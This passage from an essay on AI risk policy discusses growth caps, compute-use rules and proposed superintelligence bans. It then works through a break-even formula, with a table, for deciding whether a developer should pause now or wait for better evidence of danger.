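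*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) argues mathematically for limiting how fast a technology grows. People learn about a technology's dangers partly by scaling it up and partly by letting time pass. Scaling up is risky because they may be unable to reverse it, while waiting delays the benefits. A regulator doesn't know what the company developing the technology privately knows, or how much it cares about harm to others. The paper proves that, in its model, a cap on growth in each period gives society the best guaranteed result whatever the company knows and wants. The regulator raises the cap as reassuring evidence comes in, and growing slowly in the meantime preserves the option of stopping later.

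Their model has one company and a regulator that can enforce its cap. It leaves out rivals in other countries.

What a regulator limits affects how easily it can enforce the limit. Gan compares a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe with rules about how companies use their computing power. In one proposal from the AI Futures Project, at least 70% of that power would have to serve customers and 25% would have to go to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Inspectors could check this by looking at what the chips do, though companies might argue about what counts as safety research. To enforce the ceiling, assessors would have to estimate the risk itself. But the compute rule doesn't guarantee safety, since the research it requires may achieve little.

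A simpler plan is to ban superintelligent AI. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed bans, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The campaigner Andrea Miotti supports a ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) because it would not require governments to wait for another warning shot. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the British bill, but the government called it the wrong approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

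These measures have drawbacks from the first day, whether or not the danger is real. An approval rule delays harmless models along with dangerous ones, and officials have to judge a model before anyone has trained it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a debate among legal scholars about whether such drawbacks are justified. John McGinnis sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now, because regulation would hold back AI's extraordinary benefits. Cass Sunstein, who generally criticizes precaution, accepts a large margin of safety when the possible harm is catastrophic and nobody can put a probability on it.

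### When to act before the danger is certain

Suppose a developer sees a worrying sign and can pause now or wait for better evidence. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *C* the loss from pausing, *L* the loss from a catastrophe, and *d* how much waiting lowers the chance of responding in time.

If the danger isn't real, waiting saves the developer *C*. On average this is worth (1 − *p*)*C*. If the danger is real, the developer pays *C* either way, but acting later makes it less likely to prevent the catastrophe. The average loss from this is *p* × *d* × *L*. Waiting therefore pays only if

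(1 − *p*)*C* > *p* × *d* × *L*

The two sides are equal when

*p* = *C* ÷ (*C* + *dL*)

Above this break-even probability, the developer should act now. The table sets the cost of acting at 1.

| Fall in the chance of being in time (*d*) | Catastrophe 10 times as costly as acting | 100 times as costly | 1,000 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.15 | 40% | 6% | 0.7% |
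| 0.3 | 25% | 3% | 0.3% |

The value of *d* depends on the possible warning times. In the three-case example, a three-month plan that starts immediately works two times in three. If it starts four months later, it finishes after seven months and works only in the five-year case, so *d* is one third. For a two-month wait, *d* would be zero, because the plan would still finish within six months. With the spread-out probabilities, every extra week of waiting lowers the plan's chance of working, and a four-month wait gives a *d* of about 0.15.

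The calculation also shows how people who agree about the odds can disagree about what to do. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Critics said the survey's framing encouraged alarming answers, and its questions were about the eventual outcome, not a particular warning. With a *d* of 0.3, someone who puts the danger at 10% should act now if a catastrophe would do 100 times as much harm as acting, but wait if it would do only 10 times as much.

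Henry also quotes Christiano telling an audience in November 2026 that people need to be prepared whether the probability is 5%, 50% or 90%. Preparation is easier to justify than a pause because it costs less. If it costs a tenth as much and protects equally well, the break-even probability in the 10-times case falls from 25% to about 3%, which is below even Christiano's lowest figure.

If *L* is very large, the formula can justify almost any action. Someone who values the loss at a million times the cost of acting should, under the formula, act on a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance of catastrophe. But the cost of acting can also be very large, since a pause might let a less careful rival take the lead or delay a medicine that would have saved many lives. *C* should include these harms if *L* includes every consequence of a catastrophe.

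### Waiting may not settle the question

The formula assumes that the developer will know by the end of the wait whether the danger is real. But in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) thinks the most basic disagreements about AI safety will remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, wants to pause AI development now.

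Scientific agreement can take decades. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of global warming. Svante Arrhenius estimated the effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, and scientists took about eighty years to reach something like a consensus.

Waiting saves money only if it clears a harmless model of suspicion. If a harmless model has an even chance of being cleared, and the developer acts anyway when it hasn't been, the expected saving from waiting halves. With a *d* of 0.3, the break-even probability then falls from 25% to 14% if a catastrophe costs 10 times as much as acting, and from about 3% to 1.6% if it costs 100 times as much.

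Showing that a model has no dangerous aims may be harder than showing that it has them. Henry quotes Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, as optimistic that such work can show that a model has dangerous aims. But Nanda says that failing to show this "tells us little". A developer that waits for a better test of this kind might confirm a real danger, but would rarely learn that it could safely continue.

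Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic objection is that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Cotra disagrees with them about the risk but has some sympathy for the argument, since scientific standards let people with very different starting beliefs agree on facts. The break-even calculation doesn't require a precise estimate, though, only a judgment about whether the risk is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 3%, someone who thinks the risk is "somewhere between 5% and 50%" can make that judgment, but someone who also can't rule out 0.1% can't.

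A developer can also act and gather evidence at the same time, as OpenAI did with Astra. This makes sense when the action is easy to reverse, because the developer can limit the time lost to a few weeks if the alarm is false.

### Assuming too much time or too little

If a planner assumes more warning than there is, the plan comes too late. The problem is milder in Gan's model, where a pause that starts after the risk has exceeded a ceiling can't undo the months already spent above it.

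Assuming too little time also does harm. Companies lose research time, governments acquire emergency powers that they may keep, and the public may stop listening to warnings. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Companies carried on and the next models caused no catastrophe, so anyone who asks for a pause now has to explain why the situation is different.

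Losing credibility can do enough harm to change the decision. Suppose a false alarm makes people slower to react to the next danger, and this does 1.5 times as much harm as the pause itself. The total harm from a false alarm then rises from 1 to 2.5. With a *d* of 0.3 and an *L* of 100, the break-even probability more than doubles, from about 3% to 8%, though it is still low.

People who expect very little time may also abandon slow work. A researcher who thinks everything depends on the next year has little reason to spend it on a treaty or a vaccine factory. If takeoff doesn't come until 2032, neither will be ready, even though there might have been time to finish them.

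Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that a plan is not good if it assumes more time than a possible takeoff in 2027 would allow, or if it fails with no fallback when takeoff comes later. He also said he had not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027.

This standard would rule out too much if it were applied to each project separately. A factory that takes three years to build wouldn't help in a 2027 takeoff, but it may still be worth building. The standard seems more reasonable for a company's or government's plans as a whole, which would need to include some work that is ready if the warning is short and some that keeps improving if it is long. A government that paid only for work that would be finished by the end of 2027 would get nothing new from it in later years.
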